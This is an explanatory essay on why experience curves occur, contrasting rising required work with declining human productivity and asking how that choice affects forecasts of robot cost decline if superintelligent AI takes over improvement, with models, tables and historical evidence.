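# Two explanations of experience curves: harder improvements and declining human productivity

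## Experience curves and the disagreement about superintelligence

An experience curve is the regular fall in a product's cost as its makers produce more of it. Engineers and economists have found such curves in aircraft, solar panels, computer chips and many chemicals, and forecasters use them to estimate what a technology will cost once factories have made ten or a hundred times as much of it. It is less clear why the curves exist. The rising-work explanation is that each further improvement takes exponentially more work than the last, whoever does the work. The declining-productivity explanation is that people become exponentially less productive at improving a technology as it grows more complex. Both explanations predict the same past costs. The difference matters if AI systems may one day find the improvements, because they would still face rising work but might not share the human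 decline in productivity.

### Wright's finding and its arithmetic

The curve entered the engineering literature in 1936, when T. P. Wright, director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, published graphs of how the cost of an airplane changed with the number built. According to Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, mass production of automobiles and the dream of a family airplane seem to have prompted the work. After years of gathering data, Wright had figures for only a small number of airplanes, fewer than 150 in one case and fewer than 40 in another. He plotted cost against the airplane's place in the production sequence. The curve dropped steeply and then flattened, and on logarithmic scales it became roughly a straight line.

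A straight line on two logarithmic scales is a power law:

cost of the nth unit = C × n^(−b)

Here C is the cost of the first unit, n is cumulative production (every unit made so far, including this one), and b is the learning exponent. A larger b means a steeper curve. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) describes Wright's original conjecture as applying only to a given model of airplane made by a given plant. Later writers extended it to whole industries and to world production.

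Ahern and Ritschel (2025), writing on defence budgets, describe Wright's result as a fall in the cumulative average cost, the average over all airplanes built to date, while many later studies use the cost of the latest unit. For a power law, the choice hardly affects the slope on logarithmic scales. If the average falls as n^(−b), total spending grows as n^(1−b), and the cost of one more unit is close to (1 − b) times the average. The line for unit cost is therefore lower than the line for average cost and nearly parallel to it.

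Each doubling of n multiplies cost by 2^(−b), so cost falls by the same percentage each time. This percentage, 1 − 2^(−b), is called the learning rate. If the learning rate is 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b ≈ 0.32. At that rate, if the thousandth unit costs $100, the two-thousandth costs $80, the four-thousandth $64 and the eight-thousandth about $51. Cost reaches $50 near unit 8,600, after about 3.1 doublings. In general, cost halves after 1/b doublings, so b, the learning rate and the number of doublings that halves the cost can each be calculated from either of the others.

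In the same example, the first halving, from $100 to $50, takes about 7,600 further units, and the next, to $25, takes about 65,000 more. To reach $10, the makers must produce about 1,280,000 units in total. Each equal percentage reduction requires more additional units than the last, and both explanations have to account for this pattern.

Twenty per cent is a realistic figure for aircraft. *Learning and Experience Curves* (1981), a review in the journal *Managerial Finance*, reports that assembly time typically falls by that much with each doubling of output. The airframe industry had two names for this relation, both given in the description of *An Airframe Production Function*, a RAND study. It was called the "Eighty Per Cent Curve" because cost falls to 80 per cent of its previous level when output doubles, and the "Minus One-third Curve" after the exponent in the equation relating cost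 to output.

Learning rates vary between programmes. Mishina studied the Boeing plant in Seattle that built the B-17 bomber during the Second World War. The five airplanes that left the plant in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each; by August 1944 the average was 15,316. A standard regression on the monthly data gives b = 0.472, or a fall of 27.9% per doubling. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) reports that the vast majority of learning rates across many studies lie between 5% and 40%.

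Solar panels show how long an experience curve can continue. Our World in Data's *Learning curves*, a 2023 article by Max Roser, reports that the price of a panel fell from $106 per watt in 1976 to $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity grew from 0.3 megawatts to nearly 579,000, or almost 21 doublings. The article puts the learning rate at 20%, in line with an average over several studies. But its two endpoints imply a rate of about 24%, since the price halved 8.1 times in 20.9 doublings, which gives b ≈ 0.39. (A footnote in the article gets 19.3% from the same numbers, but it uses the proportional price change per doubling as if it were the exponent.) The difference compounds over 21 doublings. At exactly 20%, the price would have ended near $1 per watt instead of $0.38.

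The phrase "experience curve" came later, from the Boston Consulting Group, which built its business around the idea. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, recounts the firm's 1968 claim that costs of every kind fell by 20–30% with each doubling of accumulated production, and that the decline "goes on in time without limit". Wright had been more careful and did not call his result a learning curve. Thompson reads only one of Wright's three explanations as unambiguously about an organisation learning; the other two fitted ordinary economies of scale just as well. Thompson counts the relation between cost and cumulative output among the best-documented regularities in economics, but thinks the direct evidence is too weak to support the usual explanation for it.

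Not every product has a useful experience curve. Way and colleagues note that minerals and fossil fuels mostly have an exponent near zero, and Our World in Data lists bicycles, fridges and coal power plants among the goods whose prices do not fall exponentially as production grows. A forecaster who draws an experience curve for a new product is assuming that its price will fall the way the price of solar panels has.

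### A forecast for robots

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, makes that bet about robots. Forethought, a research organisation, labels the essay a rough research note and has less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions. The essay is about a possible industrial explosion, in which automated factories build more and better automated factories and physical growth accelerates. Experience curves matter once robots can do all the physical work of making robots. If robot technology then stood still, the number of robots would grow at a constant rate, leaving aside shortages of resources. If robots became twice as easy to make, the growth rate would double. So the forecast depends on how much production it takes to halve the cost of a robot.

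Forethought found no trustworthy data on that, which is unsurprising because the world has produced fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots. It borrowed figures from other sectors. The ranges for chemicals, hardware, energy and a mostly electrical remainder come from *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), which compiled cost and production records for 62 technologies, each covering at least ten years. The figures for the aggregate economy, Moore's law and agriculture come from Bloom, Jones and colleagues, who wrote *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The figure for robots themselves comes from the investment firm ARK Invest, which did not provide its raw data.

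| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve cost | Equivalent learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 | 7% to 50% |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 | 24% to 50% |
| Energy | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2 to 5 | 13% to 29% |
| Aggregate economy | 3 | 21% |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 97% |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 | 7% to 29% |
| Robots (ARK Invest) | 1 | 50% |

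The Moore's law row looks absurd as a learning rate. No chipmaker cuts its costs by 97% each time it doubles the number of chips it has ever made. The figure measures something else. Bloom and colleagues relate technical progress to research effort, with the equation

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

where A is the level of the technology, S is the amount of research under way, α is a constant and β is the strength of diminishing returns. Summed over time, the equation makes A grow roughly as cumulative research to the power 1/β. It follows that β is the number of doublings of cumulative research needed to double A, or, if cost moves inversely with A, to halve the cost. For semiconductors, A grew by 35% a year while research productivity (the rate of improvement divided by the research effort behind it) fell by 7% a year, and 7/35 gives the 0.2 in the table. For the whole economy the same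 division gives a little over 3; a 2017 working-paper version has 3.4.

Forethought acknowledges the substitution in a footnote. It assumes that research on robots would double whenever the robot population does, and finds this roughly reasonable because twice as many robots offer twice the opportunity to collect data and run experiments. That may be right, but the table then mixes two kinds of experience. The data from Nagy and colleagues, which include transistors and memory chips, count units made. None of the ranges that Forethought takes from these data goes below one doubling.

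The forecast does not depend on the extreme value. Forethought calls Moore's law an outlier and concludes that the number of robots will probably double between one and five times before their growth rate doubles. This is still a wide range. A tenfold fall in cost requires ten times the cumulative production if cost halves with every doubling of production, but 100,000 times if each halving takes five doublings.

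### The exchange in the comments

Every figure in the table measures improvement by human workers, engineers and firms. The forecast applies those figures to a world in which AI systems do the improving, some of them perhaps superintelligent (far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work). A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum where the essay also appeared, objected to this step, suggesting that experience curves should depend on the intelligence of the improver. If humans need between 1 and 2.5 doublings to halve the cost of hardware, a superintelligence should need fewer, because it would learn faster, run fewer experiments and depend less on hands-on practice. The same would apply to chips, even though their starting figure is already much lower.

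The replier defended the forecast, arguing that the slope of the experience curve would not change even if a superintelligence learned ten times as much as people do from each experiment and each unit produced. When AI takes over from humans, the industry's effective experience suddenly becomes ten times its production count, and costs drop. After that, each doubling of production cuts cost by the same percentage as before. In the replier's example, if human-level learning would bring the doubling time of the robot population down to one month once there were 100 billion robots, superintelligent learning would do so at 10 billion.

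In the notation used above, the replier replaces n with 10n and leaves b unchanged. With a 20% learning rate, 10^(−0.32) is about 0.48, so the superintelligence makes the product for slightly less than half the human cost at every level of cumulative production. This is a one-time gain, whereas the commenter had in mind a change in b, which makes the slope steeper. For example, if the human learning rate were 20% and the machine's were 36%, with both starting from the same cost, the machine's product would cost about a ninth as much as the human one after ten doublings. After twenty, it would cost a little over 1% as much, and the ratio would keep falling.

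The two exchanged several comments, with examples that ranged from ten-year-olds running a robot factory to the building of rope bridges. The replier conceded that a superintelligence could plausibly have a better slope if experience curves arise because humans become exponentially less productive at improving a technology as it grows more complex. That decline might apply less strongly to a superintelligence. But the replier thought the normal understanding was that a more complex technology takes exponentially more work to improve.

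The contrast between the two explanations, in this form, comes from a few sentences in a comment thread. Neither participant modeled or measured how human productivity would decline, and the remark about the normal understanding came without a source. But the point matters regardless of its origin, because Forethought's table gives slopes for human improvers, and the forecast depends on whether those slopes would also apply to a superintelligence.

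## Why the two explanations produce the same curve

The commenter and the replier could agree about every past price of a solar panel or a chip and still disagree about a superintelligence. A short model shows how. In it, progress is a series of improvement steps, each of which lowers cost by the same percentage. The effort behind a step depends on how much work the step requires and how much work the improver (a person, team, firm or AI system) gets done per unit of effort.

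### The model

Let k be the number of steps taken so far. The model has three parts:

- cost after k steps = C₀ × e^(−gk)
- work that step k requires = W₀ × e^(ak)
- the improver's productivity at step k = P₀ × e^(−hk)

Here g is the size of a step, a is the rate at which the required work grows, and h is the rate at which productivity declines. In the rising-work explanation, a is positive and h is zero. In the declining-productivity explanation, h is positive, and a is zero in the pure form but positive if the two explanations are combined.

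Effort is work divided by productivity, so

effort for step k = (W₀/P₀) × e^((a+h)k)

Each step takes a constant multiple of the previous step's effort, so the latest steps make up most of the total. After the first few steps, total effort therefore also grows in proportion to e^((a+h)k).

To get from effort to production, suppose that each unit made supplies a fixed amount of effort, such as an hour of an engineer's attention or one more chance to try a change. Cumulative production n is then proportional to e^((a+h)k), which means that k equals ln(n)/(a+h) plus a constant. Putting this into the formula for cost gives

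cost = constant × n^(−g/(a+h))

This is the experience curve, with b = g/(a+h). As the number of steps increases, cost falls exponentially and the required production rises exponentially, so cost follows a power law in production.

If the learning rate is 20% and each step cuts cost by 20%, then g = 0.223 and b ≈ 0.32. This means a + h must be 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2, so each step takes twice the effort of the last. The effort could double because the work doubles while people stay equally productive, because the work stays the same while their productivity halves, or because the work grows by 41% and productivity falls by 29%.

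The decline h occurs per step, not per year. If everyone stopped improving a product for ten years, the engineers who returned to it would face the same technology with the same productivity as before, assuming they had forgotten nothing. An industry that completes three steps in a year loses three times as much productivity that year, on a logarithmic scale, as an industry that completes one. If productivity instead declined per year, for example because schools got worse, the slope would depend on the pace of production. An industry that doubled its cumulative output every year would lose less productivity per doubling than one that took five years, so its curve would be steeper.

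### What a second improver would show

The formula for b contains only the sum a + h, so adding 0.1 to a and subtracting 0.1 from h leaves the predicted costs unchanged. More data on the same kind of improver, however precise, will not separate a from h. For the same reason, the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured fits both explanations.

The Rasch model, used in exam statistics, is a close parallel. It predicts whether a person will answer a question correctly from the difference between the person's ability and the question's difficulty. *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance* (2024) explains that adding the same constant to every ability and every difficulty doesn't change the predictions, so the data can determine only the difference. In the model of steps, a multiple of k cancels instead of a constant.

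Repeated trials can help distinguish explanations that produce the same curve, as a recent case from AI research shows. Several analysts fitted curves to AI agents' success rates on tasks of different lengths, measured in human working time, and concluded that the risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that these curves cannot support that conclusion. A constant risk within each task fits them equally well if some tasks are riskier than others, because the successes on long tasks then come mostly from the less risky ones. Even a rising risk can fit. Running the same task twice is more informative, because the chance that both runs succeed differs between the explanations. Zhao used this method on runs published by the evaluation group METR. In an earlier release, the repeated runs were evidence against a constant or falling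 risk for all five frontier models, under several assumptions that the data cannot verify. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

For experience curves, the informative data would come from a second kind of improver working on the same steps. Give humans a starting productivity P_H and a decline h_H, and give a machine P_M and h_M. Then

human effort / machine effort at step k = (P_M/P_H) × e^((h_H − h_M)k)

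The work required cancels out, leaving the ratio of machine productivity to human productivity. If both decline at the same rate, the ratio stays constant and the machine has a one-time gain. If the machine's productivity declines more slowly, the ratio grows with every step and the machine has a steeper slope. A decline that affects all improvers equally has exactly the same effect as extra work, so the declining-productivity explanation changes the forecast only if some of the decline is specific to humans.

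Two curves give a + h_H and a + h_M, and subtracting one from the other gives h_H − h_M, the difference between the two improvers' declines. The curves give a itself only if one of the improvers is known to have no decline. A forecaster can do without a, because the difference alone determines how the slopes compare.

If h is zero and the machine is ten times as productive as people, costs are about 52% lower at every level of production and b stays at 0.32. This is the replier's one-time gain. If half of a + h is instead a human decline that the machine does not share, the denominator halves, so b doubles to 0.64 and the learning rate rises from 20% to 36%. The table adds two more extreme splits. All of these splits are illustrations, and no measurement supports them.

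| Share of a + h that is human decline | Work required, relative to the previous step | Human productivity, relative to the previous step | Human learning rate | Learning rate without the decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | × 2 | × 1 | 20% | 20% |
| Half | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 20% | 36% |
| Three quarters | × 1.19 | × 0.59 | 20% | 59% |
| All | × 1 | × 0.5 | 20% | no fixed rate |

In the last row, a machine whose productivity doesn't decline needs the same effort for every step. Its costs fall by 20% with each additional batch of the same size, so the curve is exponential rather than a power law. No technology seems likely to improve like that for long, so the pure form of the declining-productivity explanation is best treated as a limiting case.

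At a 20% learning rate, each doubling of solar capacity is one step, and capacity doubled almost 21 times between 1976 and 2019. Even with the half-and-half split, human productivity at improving solar panels would have fallen by a factor of about 1,400 over that period, and the work per step would have grown by the same factor.

The figures in the table assume that the improvers work from the first unit onwards. A machine that takes over later has a more gradual effect, unless it can also learn more than people did from the records of past production, as the replier assumed. If a machine ten times as productive as people takes over after a million units, then by two million units the industry has the equivalent of eleven million units of human experience, and costs are 42% below what they would have been under humans. The gap approaches 52% only as the new units come to far outnumber the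 old ones. The slope also changes gradually. In the half-and-half case, if the machine starts out no more productive than the people it replaces, b moves from 0.32 towards 0.64 and is about halfway there once cumulative production has tripled.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical account of the human effort needed to direct AI agents, contains the same contrast between a constant and an exponent. In that framework, better agents reduce the human effort per task, but a task twice as large still takes about twice the effort. The result depends on people specifying and checking the work, so it does not apply to factories that run without them.

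### Whether difficulty depends on the solver

The model treats the work a step requires as a property of the technology. One could object that no such property exists. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is slow for a person but trivial for a calculator, so it seems odd to ask how much work the multiplication "really" takes. If difficulty is always relative to a solver, "the task takes more work" and "people are less productive at it" may describe the same fact.

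Research on language models gives this objection some support. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) estimated the difficulty of test questions from the answers of many language models. The estimates also held for a family of models not used to produce them, but they correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), language models estimated how hard exam questions would be for students. Their estimates agreed more with one another than with the student data, and the newer GPT-5 did worse (a correlation of 0.34) than GPT-4.1 (0.44). This is evidence of how models judge difficulty, which may differ from what is difficult for them. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found that, for short answers written by children, the questions on which human graders disagreed were not reliably the ones that language models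 graded badly.

People and language models rank tasks differently, but this doesn't necessarily change the slope. A machine could find some steps unusually easy and others unusually hard, with no trend from early steps to late ones. Its effort relative to humans would then vary around a constant, giving it only a one-time gain. The slope would be steeper only if the machine's effort relative to humans fell as the steps got harder.

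This also answers the objection. If someone defines the work in a step as the number of hours humans need for it, then humans have h = 0, and a machine that copes better with complexity has a negative h. This definition changes neither the ratio of human to machine effort at each step nor the forecast. The choice between the explanations is partly a matter of wording when there is only one kind of improver, but with two kinds it becomes a question about a ratio that could be measured.

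Psychologists who study test-taking have an equation for this ratio. Van der Linden (2009), in *Conceptual Issues in Response-Time Modeling*, defines a person's speed on a question as the labour the question requires divided by the time taken, so time equals labour divided by speed. In his example, one person adds two numbers in 9 seconds and another adds four numbers in 13. The second person may well have worked faster, but we can't tell from the times alone. If each person keeps one speed throughout the test, two people's times have the same ratio on every question, apart from random variation.

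Rasch encountered this problem in 1951, as he recalls in *On Specific Objectivity*. The Danish Ministry of Social Affairs wanted to know how reading had developed in 125 former pupils who had struggled with it at school. Their teachers had given them harder texts as they improved, so their scores were not directly comparable. In January 1952, about 500 schoolchildren each read two or three of the texts aloud. When Rasch plotted each child's errors on one text against their errors on another, the two were roughly proportional. He therefore wrote the expected number of errors as a number for the child multiplied by a number for the text. Under this rule, a child who makes twice as many errors as another on an easy text also makes twice as many on a hard one.

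The rule can fail, and *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology* (Rasch, 1961) describes a test of it. Rasch grouped children by their total number of errors and calculated each group's average on every text. If weak readers had found the hard texts disproportionately hard, each text's share of the errors would have changed from group to group. The shares did not change, and Rasch wrote that his observations passed "beautifully". *Key to Objective Measurement* (Masters) explains that if the Rasch model holds, a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones give the same estimate of two people's relative ability.

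The equivalent test for experience curves would compare the effort of humans and machines on early steps and again on late ones. The log of effort is the log of work minus the log of productivity. If improvers' productivity declines at different rates, the formula gains a term that depends on both the improver and the step, and the ratio of human to machine effort changes between early and late steps.

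Some models of test-taking include such a term. Fox, Klotzke and Simsek (2023), in *R-package LNIRT for joint modeling of response accuracy and times*, give each question a "time discrimination", a number that multiplies the effect of a person's speed. If this number is the same for all questions, a faster person saves the same percentage of time on each. If it were larger for harder questions, the faster person's advantage would grow with difficulty, as it does for an improver with a smaller h. Fox and colleagues think it more natural for time discrimination to vary between questions. But their software has no option for explaining this variation, because they find it very small.

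Constant ratios therefore seem to be a fair approximation among people taking tests, but this is little evidence about machines. Rasch stressed that such comparisons hold only within a frame of reference, meaning a particular set of people and tasks. The Danish schoolchildren were similar to one another, and the texts covered a narrow range of difficulty. A superintelligence improving a robot factory would be a new kind of solver, working on tasks far outside the range anyone has tested.

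In one comparison, the ratio between people and machines is clearly not constant. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used open-ended programming problems on which a solver can keep improving a score. They compared two AI agents with past human contestants over several days in a contest from the Japanese platform AtCoder. The agents improved quickly at first but levelled off within a day, while the humans kept improving and the ten best overtook both agents. The agents needed far less time than people to reach a modest rating, but more time to reach a high one, if they could reach it at all.

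In this comparison the machines have the flatter curve, the reverse of what the commenter expected from a superintelligence. Liu and colleagues think that the humans kept learning about the problem while the agents did not. Across 14 problems, the agents eventually gained less than they would have by restarting many times and keeping the best attempt. Later systems may not have this weakness, and a few days on one contest problem are very different from decades of falling production costs. Still, the result makes it hard to assume that the ratio is constant.

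### A curve that comes from the environment

The replier's position would be stronger if the slope came from the technology alone. Novikov (2026), in *Learning Curves in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues for something close to this. In his basic model, a learner meets a series of situations, such as faults in assembly work, and masters each one the first time it occurs. The learner's error is the probability that the next situation is new.

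The shape of the curve then depends on how often the situations occur. If there are K situations and all are equally likely, the error after D trials is about e^(−D/K), an exponential. If a few are common and most are rare, with the rth most common having a probability proportional to r^(−(1+z)), the error falls as a power law with exponent z/(1+z). The learner soon masters the common situations, and those that remain are ever rarer and take ever longer to turn up. With z = 0.5 the exponent is 1/3, the same as in the "Minus One-third Curve" of the airframe industry. (The match assumes that the part of cost which learning can remove is proportional to the error.)

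In this model, a worse learner's curve has the same exponent as a better learner's. A learner with only a one-in-ten chance of mastering a new situation each time it occurs needs about ten times as many trials to reach any given error. The better learner has a one-time gain, as the replier said. Novikov concludes that the shape of a learning curve "characterizes chiefly the environment" and only secondarily the learner.

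His more general model also allows the opposite case. Let all situations be equally common, but let the learner's chance of mastering a new one fall as the learner's overall level rises. If the chance falls as a power m of the remaining error x, then

change in x per trial = −constant × x^(1+m)

and x falls as a power law with exponent 1/m. Cost in the model of steps follows the same equation, with m = 1/b, or about 3.1 for a 20% learning rate. Here the environment is uniform and the power law comes entirely from the learner's decline. Novikov's framework therefore contains both explanations of experience curves, and its environmental thesis holds only for learners whose chance of mastering something new does not fall in this way.

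Novikov identifies three mechanisms that produce power laws of the same shape: a wide range of common and rare situations, averaging the results of learners who differ in speed, and a mathematically similar mixture of fast and slow components within a single learning process. He considers it practically impossible to tell them apart from observed curves. The thesis about the environment therefore needs other evidence, and Novikov suggests looking for it in machine learning, where an experimenter knows the structure of the learner and can change the environment at will.

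The model also treats each situation as either mastered or not, so experience with one never helps with another. Novikov acknowledges that this leaves out transfer, interference between skills, and generalization. A superintelligence might make the most difference in these areas, since a learner with a good theory of metal fatigue can deal with cracks it has never seen.

How much this would change the slope depends on the kind of generalization. If each encounter taught the learner ten equally rare situations instead of one, the learner would progress as if it had done ten times as many trials, which is again a one-time gain. But if the number learned at once increased as situations became rarer, the exponent would rise. For example, if z = 0.5 and the number grew with the square root of the rank r, the exponent would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and the learning rate from about 21% to 29%.

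## Whether accumulated production causes costs to fall

Both explanations assume that production causes improvement. In the model of steps, every unit made supplies a fixed amount of effort, and in Novikov's model every trial is a chance to meet a new fault. A graph of cost against cumulative production cannot establish that production causes costs to fall, because the graph can look exactly the same if costs fall for an unrelated reason while production grows.

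### A power law without learning

Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Suppose that cost falls at a steady rate μ, for whatever reason, while cumulative production n grows at a steady rate r:

cost = C₀ × e^(−μt)

n = n₀ × e^(rt)

The second equation says that production reaches n at time t = ln(n/n₀)/r. Putting this into the first gives

cost = C₀ × (n/n₀)^(−μ/r)

This is an experience curve with b = μ/r, although production has no effect on cost in either equation.

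Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, measured b, μ and r separately for 51 products and found that b was usually close to μ/r. The exponent b therefore depends heavily on how fast output grows. For example, the costs of isopropyl alcohol and wind turbines both fell by nearly 4% a year, but cumulative production grew by about 2% a year for the alcohol and more than 40% for the turbines. The resulting exponents are 1.68 and 0.07, or learning rates of 69% and 5%. Some of this difference arises because Lafond and colleagues' method of estimating production before the records begin raises the exponents of slow-growing products. Even so, it is hard to believe that alcohol makers learned so much more from each doubling of cumulative production, and part of the fall in their costs probably came with the passage of time.

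Lafond and colleagues also used six years of data at a time to forecast later costs, first from production and then from time alone, and checked both forecasts against what happened. The production-based forecasts were only slightly more accurate, even though they used the output each industry went on to achieve. In the vast majority of cases, the two methods erred in the same direction and by a similar amount. Nagy and colleagues had also found in 2013 that production predicted costs slightly better than time did.

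This near-tie is only weak evidence against learning. Cumulative production is a sum over many years, so one good or bad year barely changes its growth. For ethylene, the growth of annual output varied by about 5 percentage points from year to year, but the growth of cumulative output varied by only half a point. Because cumulative output rises so steadily, it cannot predict costs much better than the date alone, even if it is the true cause of their fall.

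Products whose output did not rise steadily are more informative, but the earlier studies that Lafond and colleagues review disagree about them. Funk and Magee found large improvements in technologies with little accumulated production. Magee and co-authors, who measured experience by patents, found that costs fell exponentially in fields where patenting did not grow exponentially. But Alberth, who also tested forecasts on held-back data, found that experience predicted costs far better than time did.

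### Nordhaus's objection

Cheaper products sell better, so part of the correlation may run from cost to production. The economist William Nordhaus built this into a small model in 2014, which Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, restate. Costs fall at a rate v because of outside progress, such as better materials from other industries, and also fall through learning, with a true exponent b. Demand grows at a rate d on its own, and by a further ε per cent for each 1% fall in cost. With steady growth,

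μ = v + b × r

r = d + ε × μ

and someone who plots cost against cumulative production will find

apparent exponent = μ/r = (v + b × d)/(d + ε × v)

A product can have an experience curve even with no learning at all (b = 0). If outside progress lowers its cost by 3% a year, demand grows by 5% a year, and each 1% fall in cost adds a further 1% to sales, then output grows by 8% a year. The apparent exponent is 3/8, which is a learning rate of 23%. The curve would look ordinary to a forecaster, but a government that paid for extra production would not lower the cost by doing so. If the true learning rate is 7% and the other figures are unchanged, the apparent rate is still far too high, at 26%.

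The usual remedy is to estimate the effects of time and cumulative production together. But when both rise steadily, the data provide almost no way to separate their effects, and the estimates become unstable. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that adding a time trend changed exponents in Nordhaus's results by more than a factor of ten. Better estimates require products whose output jumped and fell for reasons unrelated to their cost.

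### Output set by a war

Demand for American military equipment in the Second World War depended little on price. In 1940 price was one of twelve official criteria for placing contracts. By March 1942 there were only three criteria, and price was not among them. A review board noted in 1943 that "the criterion is not low costs but victory". Output also rose and fell sharply. Ford began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production steeply by the following spring. Yet the labour used to make each car fell more or less continuously, roughly along a straight line when plotted against cumulative production on logarithmic scales.

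Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer used three data sets: monthly labour hours for 152 series of aircraft, ships and vehicles; an early and a late unit cost for each of 523 military products, from a formerly classified handbook; and price indices for contracts placed by branches of the War Department. In each set, they split the fall in cost into a part that followed cumulative production and a part that followed time. The learning rates below come from their exponents.

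| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share of the fall in cost due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour hours | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices | 12% | 7% | 46% |

*Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the published version, also concludes that overall, experience and time contributed about equally to the fall in costs. Once the equation included both, the number of units made in a given month had almost no effect, so ordinary economies of scale do not seem to explain the result.

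The estimates are firmest for the labour data and weakest for the contract data. In the contract data, the effect of experience disappears when each branch of the War Department is given its own time trend, although the margin of error is wide. The split between experience and time also depends on how much of each product manufacturers are assumed to have built before the war. For aircraft, the study assumes earlier experience equal to a fifth of wartime output, since the industry built about 60,000 planes before the war and about 300,000 during it. Other plausible assumptions raise the share due to time, but not above about 70%.

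Mishina studied Boeing's B-17 plant and rejected cumulative production as the source of its savings. Productivity there stopped rising when Boeing scaled production down. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer report that this pattern does not hold across their larger dataset.

The wartime study is good evidence that a surge in production lowers costs, but much weaker evidence about how. Cumulative production in these data is a proxy for everything that grew along with a product's output, including workers' practice, research and new ways of organising a plant, and the study has no monthly research figures for individual products. Most of the designs were also fixed, whereas chips and solar panels have gone through one design after another. Boeing, for example, froze the B-17's design after building 134 of an eventual 6,981.

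A forecast for a fast-growing industry should still account for the split between experience and outside progress. An industry that does ten years of production in one gets ten years of experience but only one year of outside progress. Suppose a product has an apparent learning rate of 20%, but half of the exponent reflects time. A sudden tenfold rise in cumulative production would then cut its cost by 31%, instead of the 52% the curve predicts.

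### Research that looks like learning

Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, estimated learning curves for 221 specialty chemicals made by one Fortune 500 firm, then used the firm's cost and research records and its staff's knowledge to find out why some curves were steeper than others. The link between cost and cumulative output was strongest for products on which the firm had launched specific initiatives, above all research on the production process. Experience in making the chemicals generally had not prompted or informed that research.

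The firm directed its research at the chemicals it had already made in large amounts, because it expected to keep making them in large amounts and a saving per kilogram is worth more on a larger volume. Their costs fell as their output accumulated, much as an experience curve predicts, but the cause was this incentive to do research rather than learning from production. This result comes from one firm in one industry and may not carry over to aircraft assembly, where a worker repeats the same job hundreds of times.

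The effects of investment can also be mistaken for learning. In a 1965 study of Liberty ships, the standard American cargo ships of the Second World War, Rapping attributed the fall in labour per ship to production experience. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer recount that Peter Thompson later collected better data on the shipyards' capital and found that most of the improvement came from more equipment. Practice does have its own effect, at least in individuals. Psychologists have measured people getting faster at rolling cigars and reading inverted text, and in an experiment the direction of causation is clear.

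*The structure of technological learning* (Atouife and Jenkins, 2026) describes the standard experience curve as using deployment as a proxy for all these mechanisms at once. The mix of mechanisms varies even within one product. The cost of solar modules fell mainly through better designs, automation and larger factories, while the cost of the rest of a solar installation depends more on system design and installers' skill. Deployment does not guarantee that costs will fall. For example, nuclear reactors have become more expensive over time globally, although evidence from South Korea suggests that local learning is possible.

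### Four ways to count experience

A forecaster can measure experience in units made, research effort, investment or time. In a growing industry, units, research and investment often all grow exponentially. If cost falls exponentially over time, it then follows a power law in each of them. By Sahal's formula, the exponent of each power law is the rate at which cost falls divided by the rate at which the chosen measure grows. A measure that grows more slowly therefore gives a steeper curve, whether or not it causes costs to fall.

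For computer chips, the number of doublings needed to halve cost depends on whether one measures production or research effort. In data from Lafond and colleagues, cumulative production of transistors doubled about every 1.2 years and cost halved about every 1.4 years, so a halving took 1.2 doublings of production. For DRAM, a common type of memory chip, it took 1.5. Forethought's figure of 0.2 for Moore's law is measured in doublings of research effort, which took about ten years each, based on figures from Bloom and colleagues.

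A commenter on Forethought's essay questioned the 0.2 and suggested about 2, citing an AI system's answer that chip costs fall by 20–30% with each doubling of production. That range implies 1.9 to 3.1 doublings of production for each halving of cost, which is more than the historical data show. But the commenter was right that 0.2 is far too low for a count of chips.

The difference matters for robots because Forethought assumes that research on them will double whenever their number does. Chips have not followed that rule, since the number of transistors ever made doubled very roughly eight times for each doubling of research effort. Forethought's figure for the whole economy is three doublings of research for each halving of cost. If research doubles as often as the number of robots, cost halves after three doublings of robots. If research grows as slowly relative to output as it did for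 chips, halving the cost takes about 25 doublings of robots. If research doubles three times for each doubling of robots, it takes one. These are not forecasts, but they span a much wider range than the one to five doublings that Forethought considers likely.

AI makes the last case possible. Human research has depended on training and paying more people, often out of sales. Research done by AI can grow when someone runs more copies of a system or gives it more computing time, which takes chips and electricity but not more robots. Before it has built any robots, an AI system that expects to build a billion of them also has the incentive that Sinclair and colleagues found at the chemicals firm.

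In the model of steps, this breaks the assumption that each unit supplies a fixed amount of effort. If AI supplies ten times as much thinking per robot and the multiple stays at ten, the result is a one-time gain. If thinking per robot keeps growing, so that total effort rises as n^s with s above 1, the exponent becomes

b = s × g/(a + h)

With s = 2 and a human learning rate of 20%, the new rate is 36%. This matches the half-and-half case, where a machine avoids half of the slowdown because its productivity declines less. Here, though, the work grows and productivity declines as fast as before. A steeper curve under AI would therefore be poor evidence for the declining-productivity explanation unless someone had also measured research effort and plotted cost against it.

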